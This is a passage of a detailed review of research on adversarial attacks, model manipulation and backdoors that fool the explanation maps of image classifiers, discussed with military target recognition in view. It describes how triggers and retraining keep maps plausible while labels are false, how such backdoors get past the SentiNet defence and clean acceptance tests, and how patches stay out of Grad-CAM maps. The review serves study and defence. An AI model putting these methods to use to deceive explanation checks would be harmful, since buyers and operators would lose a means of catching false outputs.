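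For comparison, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary attack, projected gradient descent, which reduces the prediction loss and ignores the map. Each step changes each pixel by up to 1/255 of the brightness range, then pulls back any pixel that differs from its original value by more than ε = 0.031, or about 8 of 255 brightness steps. ADV² uses the same framework. It runs several hundred steps of the ordinary attack, which quickly reach a wrong label, before it starts to repair the map.

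Zhang and colleagues attacked four explainers that work in different ways:

- GRAD is the plain gradient map.
- CAM, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, adds up the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, using the final layer's weights for the chosen class.
- MASK searches for the smallest part of the image that the network needs, by replacing parts with noise until the class probability drops.
- RTS uses a second network, trained in advance to produce this kind of mask in one pass.

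MASK was the hardest to attack because it runs a separate search for every image, so the attacker cannot simply calculate how changing a pixel will affect the finished map. ADV² therefore alternates between improving its estimate of the mask and adjusting the image, with each adjustment taking into account how the mask would change one step later. About every 50 rounds, it replaces the estimate with MASK's actual output because the estimate gradually diverges from it.

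The test used 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs for each of two networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169, with a false class drawn at random for each photograph. ADV² produced the false label for 100 per cent of the images against GRAD, CAM and RTS on both networks, and against MASK for 98 per cent on ResNet-50 and 96 per cent on DenseNet-169. The networks' average confidence in the false labels was at least 0.98. Requiring a particular map therefore barely reduced the attacker's control over the label.

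#### How closely the maps matched

Zhang and colleagues compared maps by their intersection over union. They used a threshold to divide each map's cells into highlighted and unhighlighted, then divided the number of cells highlighted in both maps by the number highlighted in at least one. Identical maps score 1, and maps with no highlighted cell in common score 0.

The score is the number of cells highlighted in both maps divided by the number highlighted in at least one. For MASK on ResNet-50, the average score against the map of the unaltered image was 0.65 for ADV² and 0.21 for the ordinary attack. If two maps each highlight 100 cells, they score 0.65 when they share 79 cells (79/121) and 0.21 when they share 35 (35/165). For RTS, whose maps are nearly all-or-nothing to begin with, the averages were 0.93 for ADV² and 0.29 for the ordinary attack.

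Zhang and colleagues counted a map as plausible if it scored above 0.5, a threshold they borrowed from object detection. In the example, that takes 67 shared cells out of 100. The average ADV² score was above 0.5 for all four explainers and lowest for GRAD. They attribute GRAD's lower score to the attack's use of the gradient to change the label, which makes it difficult to leave the gradient map intact. Grad-CAM, used in several of the military proposals and defences described earlier, offered no better protection than CAM. The attack changed the label every time, and the original and altered maps differed by an average of 0.07 per pixel, compared with 0.22 for the ordinary attack.

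The success rate of 96 to 100 per cent counts only labels. An average overlap of 0.65 could come from maps that all score close to 0.65, or from a mixture of near-perfect and poor ones. Readers can't tell from the published averages how often the same image had both a false label and a map scoring above 0.5, which is the rate relevant to an explanation check.

The altered photograph looks the same to a person as the original, so an operator who sees a delivery van labelled "tank" can spot the mistake without an explanation map. This experiment drew its false classes at random from the other 999, so many of the errors would have been this obvious. The attack is more dangerous where objects are hard to identify by eye, as with radar images, vehicles only a few pixels long, or two types of launcher that look alike. It is also more dangerous where a program compares the maps and nobody looks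 at the picture.

Zhang and colleagues included one task of this harder kind. They attacked a competition-winning network that sorts photographs of skin lesions into seven diagnoses, which most people cannot tell apart by eye. The overlap with the original maps exceeded 0.62 for every explainer. Another version of the attack moved pixels slightly instead of changing their brightness directly. It still produced maps much closer to the originals than an ordinary attack that also moved pixels, although MASK resisted it better than the other explainers.

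### A map in a place the attacker chose

An attacker might want to change the explanation map rather than preserve it. If the network classifies a truck as an air-defence vehicle, the most convincing map would highlight the part of the truck that an operator could mistake for launch tubes.

Zhang and colleagues tested this freedom with random targets. For each image, they drew a rectangle or circle of random size, angle and position, and set the target map to 1 inside the shape and 0 outside. The attack also had to make the network predict a random false label. On ResNet-50, it produced that label for 99 per cent of images when the explanation method was MASK and 100 per cent for the other methods.

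The attack moved the maps toward the requested shape, but more successfully for some explanation methods than others. With CAM, the average difference per pixel was 0.04 from the requested shape and 0.50 from the original map, so the attacker had almost complete control. The two figures were 0.07 and 0.49 for RTS, and 0.15 and 0.42 for MASK. With GRAD they were 0.10 and 0.16, so the map was only somewhat closer to the requested shape than to the original.

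In a second test, the researchers took the target map from an unaltered photograph of another class. All the labels changed as requested, and the new maps resembled their targets. The researchers chose a class different from the false label to test whether they could control the label and the map separately. A deceiver would instead want a map that fits the false label. Given this much control, such a map is probably achievable on a computer, but the tests used random shapes and mismatched classes, so they didn't measure how convincing it would be to an operator.

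### Transfer between explainers

The attacker in these tests knew which explainer the system used. To test attacks aimed at the wrong explainer, Zhang and colleagues took images built against one explainer and computed their maps with the other three, all on ResNet-50. The table gives the average difference per pixel from the map of the unaltered image, where 0 means identical maps. Each row is an explainer the system might use, and each column is an attack. The last column shows the ordinary attack, which doesn't try to preserve any map.

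| Explainer in use | Attack on GRAD | Attack on CAM | Attack on MASK | Attack on RTS | Ordinary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GRAD** | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **CAM** | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| **MASK** | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| **RTS** | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

The attack works well only when the attacker correctly guesses which explainer will be used. An image built against GRAD has a GRAD map that differs from the original by 0.04, but its CAM map is slightly further from the original than the CAM map produced by the ordinary attack. Images built against MASK do even worse when RTS is used to explain them, with a difference of 0.74. Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer poorly between explainers.

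Images built against CAM still beat the ordinary attack under all three other explainers, most clearly under RTS, with 0.13 against 0.22. The table doesn't show whether an operator would notice a difference of 0.13. The false label also persists whichever explainer the operator uses, because the network stays the same. Running several explainers side by side might expose the attack, though the attacker could add a map loss for each of them.

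### Attacks with less knowledge of the system

In these early experiments, which appeared between 2017 and 2019, the attacker always had white-box access to the network. Later researchers have tried two ways of attacking with less access.

*Single-Class Target-Specific Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2023) presents SingleADV, another attack designed to preserve the explanation. It computes one pattern of pixel changes for a whole class of objects. When the attacker adds the pattern to photographs of dogs, for example, the network labels them as geese, but the explanation maps still cover the dogs. Adding the same pattern to a photograph of a tractor or a wolf doesn't change the label, which makes the attack less likely to arouse suspicion.

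Across four networks and three explainers (CAM, GRAD and MASK), the pattern made the networks give the false label to an average of 74% of images (a fooling ratio of 0.74), with an average confidence of 0.78. Both figures are lower than those for ADV², as expected, because ADV² tailors its changes to each image. An enemy may still prefer the pattern for attacking a recogniser on a drone, which processes many frames a second. No attacker could run hundreds of computational steps for each frame, but a pattern prepared in advance could be used on any frame that contained the right kind of vehicle. The attacker would still have to add it to the frames inside the system.

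Abdukhamidov and colleagues also built a black-box version, which does not require knowing the network's weights. The attacker trains a "student" network to imitate the outputs of the hidden "teacher", then computes the pattern on the student. The researchers report that this also works. However, the attacker needs enough of the teacher's outputs to train the student, and the makers of a military recogniser would have good reason to withhold them.

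#### A single-step attack from outputs alone

Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, pursued the prediction-preserving aim without any gradients or any repeated search. Their attack, published in November 2025, has three steps. The attacker first submits the original photograph and notes the runner-up, the class with the second-highest probability. If the photograph shows a dog, this might be a cat. The attacker then finds a photograph that the network very confidently labels "cat", asks the system to explain it, and selects the pixel values with the highest positive attributions. Finally, the attacker blends those values into the dog photograph at the same positions:

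new value = (1 − α) × dog value + α × cat value.

With α = 0.06, a dog value of 200 and a cat value of 50 give 0.94 × 200 + 0.06 × 50 = 191. All other values stay the same.

The attacker does not need access to the network's weights, but the system must return its predictions and maps for images the attacker chooses. A public website might allow that, but an enemy would probably need a captured device or a commercial product with the same software. The attack aims only to change the map as much as possible, and the attacker cannot choose which parts of the image the map highlights.

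Pesce and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet photographs with the convolutional network ResNet-18 and the vision transformer ViT-B16. They measured the change in the map by adding up the absolute differences and dividing by the total of the original map. The result would be 200 per cent if the map kept the same total but moved to entirely different pixels. For comparison, they added random noise. The table gives the percentage changes in the map for the explainer DeepLIFT SHAP with α = 0.06.

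| Share of positive features used | ResNet-18, attack | ResNet-18, noise | ViT-B16, attack | ViT-B16, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 39.8 | 41.2 | 87.1 | 43.0 |
| **10%** | 52.8 | 49.9 | 109.3 | 56.3 |
| **40%** | 79.5 | 66.0 | 144.3 | 82.1 |

On the transformer, the attack changed the maps about twice as much as noise did, and at the 10 per cent setting it shifted the network's confidence by only 2.4 per cent on average. On ResNet-18, noise changed the maps more than the attack did in all ten settings that used 5 per cent of the features or fewer, and about as much at 10 per cent. Most of the effect on ResNet-18 therefore comes from the maps' sensitivity to almost any disturbance, and choosing the cat carefully adds little.

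The measure also has the weakness seen in the first experiments with random noise. It adds up differences pixel by pixel, so a map can score a change of 50 per cent and keep its general shape. Pesce and colleagues used an image-similarity formula to judge whether the alterations were visible, and they acknowledge that their settings produced changes ranging from invisible to quite visible. The study is good evidence that someone with very little access can disturb a map, but weaker evidence that the disturbance would mislead an operator.

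### Models that match images with text

Newer recognition systems often use vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text. CLIP, a widely used family of such models, converts an image and a phrase into two lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. Users can therefore name a class, such as "bench", without training the model on it. To explain a match, software divides the image into patches and compares each patch with the phrase. This produces a coarse heatmap, which may have only 7 by 7 cells for an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

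*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, workshop paper, May 2026) describes X-Shift, an attack that changes these heatmaps while preserving the model's prediction. In one example, CLIP still matches the photograph with "bench", but the heatmap moves from the bench to unrelated parts of the scene. X-Shift alters pixels so that some patches resemble a different phrase, such as "ground", and penalises any loss of similarity between the whole image and the original label.

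They call the attack grey-box and write that it needs no access to the model's parameters. But the attack calculates gradients through the model at every step, which in practice usually requires a copy of the model. Anyone can download CLIP's weights, but an attacker could not do this with a private model.

The predictions hardly changed, with a largest reported shift in probability of 0.004 across three datasets and three versions of CLIP. The effect on the heatmaps varied widely by dataset. The top-ranked cells of the original and altered maps had an average intersection over union of 0.45 to 0.55 on ImageNet, 0.56 to 0.61 on MS-COCO, a set of everyday scenes, and 0.73 to 0.87 on Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs. If each map had 100 highlighted cells, the two maps would share 62 to 71 of them on ImageNet and 84 to 93 on Flickr30k.

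Babadi and Karimipour describe these results as a consistent degradation of the explanations, which is hard to reconcile with the Flickr30k figures. By the 0.5 mark that Zhang and colleagues used, the average altered map would still count as matching the original in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and model. This comparison is rough because the two teams selected the highlighted cells differently. High overlap meant success for the ADV² attacker, who wanted the map to stay the same, but for X-Shift it means that the map often didn't move far. The published examples show striking shifts, but the averages suggest that many images gave smaller ones.

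The attack also worked on other versions of CLIP, but less well. When Babadi and Karimipour built and tested the altered images on the same version, the overlap was between 0.44 and 0.47. When they built the images on ViT-B/32 and tested them on the larger ViT-L/14, the overlap was 0.63, meaning the map moved less.

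## Experiments that alter the model

Most attacks on the input must be computed afresh for each image. Noppel's doctoral thesis, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (2026), reports that such an attack on a small network with Grad-CAM maps takes about 90 seconds for ten images on a consumer graphics card. An attacker who alters the model does the work once, before the system enters service, and the network then produces false maps for any number of images.

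### Retraining with a penalty on the map

The attacker takes a finished network and continues its training to reduce a sum like the one in the ADV² attack, but adjusts the network's weights instead of an image's pixels:

total loss = classification loss + λ × map penalty.

The classification loss keeps the labels correct, and the map penalty measures how far the network's attribution maps are from those the attacker wants. As before, λ sets the balance between the two. Suppose the original weights give a classification loss of 1.00 and a map penalty of 0.80, and another set gives 1.03 and 0.05. With λ = 1 the totals are 1.80 and 1.08, so training moves towards the second set. The network loses a little accuracy, and its maps now nearly match the attacker's. Such weights exist because real images leave most of a network's slopes undetermined, as the theorem about models that agree on all real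 data showed.

In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) retrained three ImageNet classifiers (VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121) to make either Grad-CAM or layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) produce four kinds of false map. The first highlights a frame around the edge of every picture. The second lowers the scores of the pixels that originally ranked highest, and the third moves the map's centre of mass. The fourth swaps the maps of two classes, so that the explanation for "African elephant" highlights a fire engine in the same picture.

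For the first three kinds, Heo and colleagues set a threshold for a successful change and counted how many of 10,000 validation images met it. Grad-CAM was easier to manipulate than LRP. Between 96 and 99.9 per cent of its maps lost their original top pixels, and between 82 and 97 per cent moved to the frame. For LRP, the success rate ranged from 27 per cent for the frame on DenseNet121 to 99.9 per cent for the shifted centre of mass on VGG19.

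Retraining reduced accuracy only slightly. The original ResNet50 ranked the right class first for 76.1 per cent of the validation images, and the retrained versions did so for 73.0 to 75.9 per cent. VGG19 fell from 72.4 per cent to between 70.4 and 72.1, and DenseNet121 from 74.4 to between 71.7 and 73.7. Heo and colleagues put the loss at around 2 per cent, which is fair for most of the models, though one version of ResNet50 lost 3.1 points.

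Heo and colleagues tested whether retraining had changed which pixels the network relied on, which would make the new maps accurate. Using one retrained DenseNet121, they disturbed the input pixels in order of importance and recorded how fast the class score fell. With the order given by the original map, the score fell as fast on the retrained network as on the original one, so the retrained network still relied on much the same pixels. With the order given by the retrained network's own map, the score fell more slowly than with a random order. The new map was therefore unfaithful, at least by this indirect test.

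#### Whether fooling one explainer fools the others

The table shows the percentage of images whose map moved to the frame. Each row lists the explainer that the retraining targeted and the explainer that then produced the map.

| Retrained against | Map made with | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grad-CAM** | Grad-CAM | 89.2 | 97.3 | 81.8 |
| **Grad-CAM** | LRP | 5.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
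| **Grad-CAM** | Gradient | 0.0 | 0.0 | 92.1 |
| **LRP** | LRP | 87.5 | 83.2 | 26.6 |
| **LRP** | Grad-CAM | 0.8 | 42.1 | 35.7 |
| **LRP** | Gradient | 66.8 | 81.1 | 88.2 |

In Heo and colleagues' experiments, retraining a model to fool LRP usually disturbed the gradient maps too, while retraining it to fool Grad-CAM barely changed the LRP maps. They present this transfer between explainers as one of their main findings and suggest that it happens because all three explainers use gradients in some form, but they don't explain the asymmetry. An attacker who didn't know which explainer would be used could not have relied on any of these models, and a buyer who compared Grad-CAM with LRP would have detected most of the models retrained to fool Grad-CAM.

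The swapped maps are the most relevant to target recognition, because they highlight a real object instead of an empty border. Heo and colleagues tested them on 200 collages that contained both elephants and fire engines. On VGG19, retraining against LRP swapped about 95 per cent of the LRP maps and 96.5 per cent of the Grad-CAM maps. It swapped only about a third of the LRP maps on ResNet50 and none on DenseNet121. The attack depends heavily on the network, and the test was narrow because it used only one pair of classes in artificial collages.

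SmoothGrad, which adds noise to the image many times and averages the resulting gradient maps, was harder to manipulate. On VGG19, Heo and colleagues could move its maps to the frame only by losing around 10 per cent in top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose true class is among the network's five best guesses. An ordinary accuracy test would reveal a loss of that size. They concluded that explainers which combine gradients from many points are much harder to fool.

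#### Reproducing a chosen picture

Experiments by Anders and colleagues are evidence against extending that conclusion to integrated gradients, which also combines gradients from many points. The researchers retrained networks so that the map for every image would show the number 42. Their loss also penalised any difference between the new network's outputs and the original's, so the new network was trained to reproduce the original's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

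They used three sets of small images: handwritten digits, items of clothing, and the everyday objects of CIFAR-10. On test images not used in training, the maps had a structural similarity of about 0.8 to the target, where 1 means identical, and accuracy changed by about 0.2 per cent. A single retrained network produced the 42 under the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and integrated gradients. The result for integrated gradients goes beyond their theorem. It may not extend to large photographs, which they did not test.

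An operator would soon notice if the explanation map for every picture showed a 42. But some recognisers crop the picture around each detected object before they classify it, so a vehicle always sits in the middle. A fixed map that highlighted the middle would look right for every detection, including the false ones. Developers could also alter a biased model in this way to make it look fair to an auditor.

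Honest developers sometimes train models in nearly the same way. They add a penalty that pushes the map towards the object and away from the background, hoping the network will stop relying on the background. Noppel and Wressnegger point out that this closely resembles an attack on the model, and ask whether such a network learns to ignore the background or only to produce maps that suggest it does. A defence contract that required maps to highlight the vehicle would encourage suppliers to train for that. Checking the maps afterwards would show that the supplier had met the requirement, but not how the network reaches its decisions.

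### Backdoors that control the map

A network that gives odd-looking false maps for every image is easy to expose, because anyone can compute a few of them. A network with a backdoor is harder to expose this way, because it gives normal maps for clean images (those without the trigger).

#### A trigger that changes only the map

Fang and Choromanska (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System*, built what they describe as the first backdoor of this kind. Its trigger moves the explanation map without changing the predicted label. The map shifts either to the border of the image or away from the features that mattered. They trained networks to recognise 200 species of bird and to find 14 diseases in chest X-rays. The trigger for the birds was a popular photo colour filter. For the X-rays it was a moiré pattern, the faint bands that appear when someone photographs a screen.

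The success rate depended mostly on the explainer. With the trigger present, 84 to 99.8 per cent of Grad-CAM maps changed as intended, but only 44 to 79 per cent of plain gradient maps did. For the third explainer, VisualBackProp, which works without gradients, 77 to 99.9 per cent of maps changed. On clean images, more than 90 per cent of the maps stayed correct in every model. These percentages depend on thresholds that Fang and Choromanska chose separately for each network and explainer after looking at the results, so small differences mean little.

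The effect on clean accuracy varied. The bird classifier based on ResNet50 scored 81.7 per cent before the attack and 82.3 per cent after the version that moves Grad-CAM maps to the border. The largest drop was in a VGG19 network, from 80.6 to 73.3 per cent. Fang and Choromanska also trained networks that fooled all three explainers at once, with accuracy comparable to that of networks trained to fool only one, so comparing several explainers would not always expose the attack.

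#### A trigger that also changes the label

In *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022) tested this kind of trigger and added two that are more dangerous. The first, a dual attack, changes the label and makes the map highlight a place the attacker has chosen. The second, an explanation-preserving attack, changes the label but keeps the map that the original network gave for the image without the trigger.

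They used 32 by 32 pixel CIFAR-10 images and a small network, ResNet20, which had an accuracy of 91.9 per cent before the attack. The trigger was a white square with a black border, 4 pixels wide, and the false label was always "automobile". The table gives the range of results across three explainers: the plain gradient, Grad-CAM, and a variant of Grad-CAM that uses relevance propagation.

| What the trigger does | Result on images with the trigger | Accuracy on clean images |
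|---|---|---|
| **Changes only the map** | 81.6–89.3% still get the right label | 90.9–91.8% |
| **Changes the label and moves the map** | 99.6–100% get the false label | 91.0–92.0% |
| **Changes the label and keeps the map** | 99.8–100% get the false label | 90.9–91.9% |

As with the attacks on inputs, the success rates near 100 per cent measure only the predicted labels, not the explanation maps. Noppel and colleagues measured the maps separately, using a structural dissimilarity score that is 0 for identical maps. When the aim was to keep the original map, the average score for Grad-CAM was 0.08 on images with the trigger and 0.04 on clean ones. For plain gradient maps, the averages were 0.20 and 0.14. Much of the mismatch in the gradient maps was therefore present without the trigger and came from the retraining.

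The map that best serves the attacker depends on the false label. If the network classifies a missile launcher as a civilian truck, the original map would contradict the label by highlighting the launch tubes, so the attacker would want a map that highlights the cab and wheels instead. The image experiments didn't test this, because their target maps were a plain square, a fixed random pattern or an inverted copy of the original map. The inverted copy was also unreliable with plain gradient maps.

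Noppel and colleagues tested an explanation made to support a false answer, using a detector of malicious Android apps. Their trigger was a set of ten web addresses, which anyone can add to an app without affecting how it runs. With the trigger, the detector classified every malicious app as harmless. The explanation listed ten features typical of harmless apps, and on average 99.9 per cent of them were ones the attacker had chosen. An analyst who checked the ten most important features would have found nothing suspicious. This is the clearest demonstration of a false answer supported by a false explanation, although a list of app features is much easier to control than an explanation map of a photograph.

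Keeping the original map proved effective against SentiNet, a published defence that uses Grad-CAM to find the region behind a prediction. SentiNet cuts out that region and pastes it onto other images to see whether it forces the same label there. This test exposes an ordinary backdoor because the map highlights the trigger. Using SentiNet's measurements, Noppel and colleagues could tell images with an ordinary trigger from clean images at least 97 per cent of the time. With the new backdoor, the figure was at most 66 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Grad-CAM no longer marked the trigger, so SentiNet cut out and tested the wrong region.

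Like the altered inputs, these backdoors transferred poorly. A network that Noppel and colleagues had trained to fool one explainer generally didn't fool the others, though there was slight transfer between Grad-CAM and the method related to it.

### Why clean test images miss the backdoor

A buyer normally tests a recogniser on images that the supplier has not seen, and accepts it if enough of the labels are right. The test images contain no trigger, so the test measures only the behaviour that the attacker deliberately preserved. Checking the maps doesn't help either, because the attacker trained the network to keep its original maps on clean images, so they still highlight the launch tubes and tracks.

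The remaining loss of accuracy, never more than one percentage point in the experiments on CIFAR-10, is too small to raise suspicion. If a buyer tests a network with a true accuracy of 91.9 per cent on 1,000 images, chance typically moves the result by about 0.9 points in either direction. The buyer also has no clean version of the network to compare it with, only a requirement such as "at least 90 per cent".

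The Android detector's F1 score, which combines two kinds of error in one number, hardly changed, from 0.679 to 0.672. But its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, fell from 66 to 57 per cent, and the share of malicious apps it caught rose from 70 to 81 per cent. A buyer who looked only at F1 would have missed this shift, and even one who noticed it would have learned only that the detector raised more false alarms, which can happen for many innocent reasons.

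Testing every possible trigger is infeasible. If each of the 16 pixels in a 4 by 4 square can take one of eight colours, there are 8¹⁶ patterns, or about 280 trillion, for a single position in the image. Real triggers can be larger, and may be a filter over the whole picture. However, an attacker has to avoid patterns that turn up by accident. Fang and Choromanska chose a common photo filter and a common camera artefact because they look innocent, but a tester might come across them for the same reason.

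The tested model may also differ from the one in service. Engineers often compress a network, or store its weights with fewer digits, so that it runs on a small onboard computer. Noppel and Wressnegger cite attacks on predictions that take effect only after such a step, and expect that attackers could do the same with explanations. A buyer therefore has to test the version that will run onboard. A buyer who suspects a backdoor has to search the model itself for signs of one, because testing it on more clean images will not reveal one.

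### Who could plant an altered model

Whoever supplies a network's weights can alter it most directly. Noppel describes an attacker who publishes or sells an altered network, and a cloud company that trains networks for clients and leaves a dormant backdoor in them. He also considers an intruder who replaces the network in a system already in use. A dishonest supplier could also alter the network through a software update, because the acceptance test covered only the earlier version.

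An attacker who can only supply training data has a much harder task. Noppel recounts a master's thesis that tried to plant an explanation backdoor through the data alone. The attacker had to alter every training image by amounts computed in advance for each training step. This worked in some settings, but it failed when the victim used a different model of graphics card or presented the images in a different order. Random changes to the images during training, such as cropping, also hindered it. Most developers shuffle their data and crop it at random, so the attack looks impractical for now.

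An ordinary backdoor is easier to plant with poisoned data, but the explanation map may then reveal the trigger. Noppel's thesis combines such a backdoor with small pixel changes, computed separately for each image, that control the map when the system is in use. The attacker doesn't have to tamper with the weights, but again needs to edit images inside the system.

The maker of a sensor could also take part in the attack. Noppel mentions hardware that adds a pattern to the picture when the attacker sends a signal. The trigger would then never appear in the scene, so neither a soldier near the vehicle nor an analyst with a second camera could see it.

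#### The objection that paint is easier

Altering a recogniser is harder than painting a vehicle, which takes an afternoon. The attacker needs a contract, an intrusion or a dishonest employee, possibly years before the war, and must either know which explainers the buyer will use or prepare for several. The researchers also planted all of these backdoors themselves, in networks they controlled. All this is a good reason to think that attacks through the model will be rarer than attacks on the scene.

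An attacker with a backdoor in the network must still paint a pattern on the object, but the pattern needs to do much less. The attacker chooses in advance which pattern the network will respond to and which explanation map it will produce, whereas a camouflage pattern used against an unaltered network can only exploit weaknesses the network already has.

It is uncertain how well a painted trigger would work, because the researchers in both studies of image backdoors added the trigger digitally. Attackers have put triggers for ordinary backdoors on real traffic signs, as Noppel notes, but a sign seen from a car is much larger in the picture than a vehicle seen from a drone. The square in the CIFAR-10 experiments covered 1.6 per cent of the image. In a drone image of 640 by 640 pixels, the same share would be a square of about 80 by 80 pixels, which could be larger than the vehicle. If the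 recogniser first crops the vehicle to 60 by 30 pixels, 1.6 per cent is only about 28 pixels. On a vehicle seven metres long, that would be a panel roughly 60 centimetres across. A crew could easily paint such a panel, but dust, shadow or a change of angle might stop the network from responding to it.

Someone who can alter the weights could install an ordinary backdoor without manipulating the explanation maps. Manipulating them is worth the extra effort only if the buyer relies on them to catch errors, so checking the maps gives the attacker a reason to do so. The risk depends on how the buyer obtains the recogniser. If a defence ministry trains its own networks on its own images and computers, an attacker has few opportunities to alter them. A ministry that downloads weights or buys a closed product, as the Raytheon researchers expected some users to do, cannot rule out a backdoor by confirming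 that the labels and maps look right on clean images.

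## Experiments with patches, paint and radar reflectors

An enemy who can't edit a drone's image files or network weights can still change what its camera records, but with much less control. Paint, dust, sunlight and the camera itself alter the colours before they reach the network, and the target vehicle's size and angle change from frame to frame. Researchers have tested such attacks at three levels of realism. In a digital test, they paste a pattern into an existing image file. In a simulated test, software draws the object and its surroundings or calculates a radar echo. In a physical test, a sensor records a real object. Much of the work on military targets doesn't include a physical test.

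### A patch that stays out of the map

An ordinary adversarial patch usually shows up in the explanation map. Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, designed a patch that avoids this. They pasted a square of 64 by 64 pixels into a corner of photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, where it covered about 8 per cent of the picture and usually missed the main object. Their program could change the pixels inside the square as much as it liked, and it adjusted them to reduce

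prediction loss + λ × share of the map that falls on the patch.

As in the ADV² attack, the prediction loss pushes the network towards a false label that the attacker chose. The map is the Grad-CAM map for that label.

This design can test a Grad-CAM map without a true map to compare it with. Only the patch has changed, so it must have caused the false label, and a map that leaves it out is unfaithful. One likely reason for such an omission is that each cell in the network's last convolutional layers draws on a large part of the picture, so a patch in one corner can affect cells elsewhere.

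The table compares the new patch with an ordinary one on two measures: the percentage of images that received the chosen false label, and the percentage of the map's total that fell on the patch. If the map were evenly coloured, 8.2 per cent of the total would fall on the patch.

| Network | Ordinary patch: false label | Ordinary patch: share of map | New patch: false label | New patch: share of map |
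|---|---|---|---|---|
| **VGG19** | 99.98 | 76.3 | 77.9 | 6.8 |
| **ResNet-34** | 100 | 61.9 | 90.3 | 8.2 |
| **DenseNet-121** | 99.9 | 71.3 | 93.6 | 5.3 |
| **GAIN** | 94.3 | 37.9 | 94.7 | 3.2 |

Keeping the attack out of the explanation map lowered the attacker's success rate at changing the label by up to 22 percentage points. It did not lower the rate on GAIN, a network which its developers had trained with object outlines so that its maps would fall on the objects. A contract requiring suppliers to train networks this way would therefore not have stopped the attack.

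The new patch was less well hidden from a second explainer, which slides a small black square over the image and records how far the score falls. On GAIN, 80 per cent of this explainer's map fell on the ordinary patch and 32 per cent on the new one. Subramanya and colleagues present the drop as evidence that the attack carries over to other explainers, but 32 per cent is still almost four times the patch's share of the picture, so an operator who compared the two explainers' maps would often have had a warning.

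Most of these patches would be useless on a battlefield, because the program computed a separate one for each photograph. The researchers also made universal patches, one for each of 20 false labels, and tested them on photographs they had not used in training. These are closer to something an enemy could print in advance. The patch's share of the map stayed below 4 per cent for every label. The network gave the false answer on at least 84 per cent of the images for every label except "cow", where the figure was 34 per cent.

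Some ordinary universal patches were also missing from the maps, although nobody had designed them to be. The patch that made the network answer "bus" received 0.0 per cent of the map, and the one for "potted plant" received 1.1 per cent. A check that relied on Grad-CAM to expose patches would have missed both.

All of these results are digital. Nobody printed or photographed a patch, and the square always faced the viewer at a fixed size. The patch was also plainly visible, so it could deceive a program that checks maps, or an operator who looks only at the map, but it would be unlikely to deceive someone who looks at the photograph. The measurements show only that the map put little heat on the patch. An unusually cold corner might still look odd and be a clue, so the researchers made a version that pushed some of the heat towards the opposite corner. The patch's own share of the heat rose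 to 15 per cent in that version.

### Camouflage designed by suppressing the map

In *Dual Attention Suppression Attack*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) used attribution maps to design a pattern for a car. Their software renders the car from many viewpoints and computes a map of the parts that support its classification. It then changes the pattern so that the highlighted regions become smaller, weaker and more broken up. The researchers expected the network to make mistakes once it stopped relying on the car, although no part of the calculation optimizes for a wrong label. A second part of the calculation keeps the pattern close to an ordinary picture, such as a smiling face, so that people take it for a normal paint job.

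Wang and colleagues target the map because they believe that different networks rely on similar parts of an object. A pattern that disrupts one network's map should therefore also work on networks the attacker has never seen. Their direct evidence for this similarity is thin, since they compared the maps of four networks on a single photograph of a panda. The finished pattern's effect on other networks is better evidence.

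They first tested it in a driving simulator, with 3,000 images of a virtual car. For the physical test, they printed the pattern, stuck it on a toy car and took 144 photographs with a phone, covering eight directions, three camera angles, two distances and three backgrounds. The first four rows of the table give the accuracy of image classifiers, and the other four give the precision of object detectors, which have to locate the car as well as name it. All figures are percentages.

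| Network | Simulated car, plain | Simulated car, camouflaged | Toy car, plain | Toy car, camouflaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Inception-V3** | 74.4 | 39.9 | 58.3 | 31.9 |
| **VGG-19** | 40.6 | 30.2 | 40.3 | 27.8 |
| **ResNet-152** | 73.5 | 32.5 | 41.7 | 29.9 |
| **DenseNet** | 71.9 | 55.4 | 46.5 | 34.0 |
| **YOLOv5** | 92.1 | 72.6 | 100 | 92.4 |
| **SSD** | 81.5 | 65.8 | 90.3 | 56.3 |
| **Faster R-CNN** | 86.0 | 62.1 | 68.1 | 44.4 |
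| **Mask R-CNN** | 89.2 | 70.2 | 93.8 | 54.9 |

When the pattern was printed instead of simulated, the average drop for the classifiers shrank from 26 points to 16, but the drop for the detectors grew from 20 to 26. The two tests used different cars and backgrounds, so the comparison is only rough. The toy was also a poor stand-in for a real vehicle, since the classifiers misclassified it in 42 to 60 per cent of the photographs even before it was camouflaged.

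Any unusual paint might produce part of the effect. In the simulator, Wang and colleagues also tried a pattern optimised only to look natural. It lowered Inception-V3's accuracy from 74 to 60 per cent, but VGG-19's rose from 41 to 50 per cent.

Wang and colleagues used the map to design the attack. They show examples of it scattering after the attack, but they didn't measure whether a wrong label came with a plausible map. A scattered map might even warn the defender. But the attack scatters the map for the car, and the operator would see the map for the false label instead.

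### The same kind of pattern on a real car

Full-size tests are rare because wrapping a car is expensive and slow. Di, Cai and colleagues describe what they believe is the first measured test of a pattern covering a whole real car. Their March 2026 preprint, *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, has not been peer reviewed. They took a pattern that an earlier project had optimised against the detector YOLOv3, fitted it to a Peugeot 307 and photographed the car outdoors from several directions and distances. The table gives the percentage of cars that each detector missed.

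| Detector | Simulation, plain | Simulation, camouflaged | Scale model, plain | Scale model, camouflaged | Real car, plain | Real car, camouflaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **YOLOv5** | 28.8 | 59.5 | 31.6 | 19.8 | 3.9 | 17.0 |
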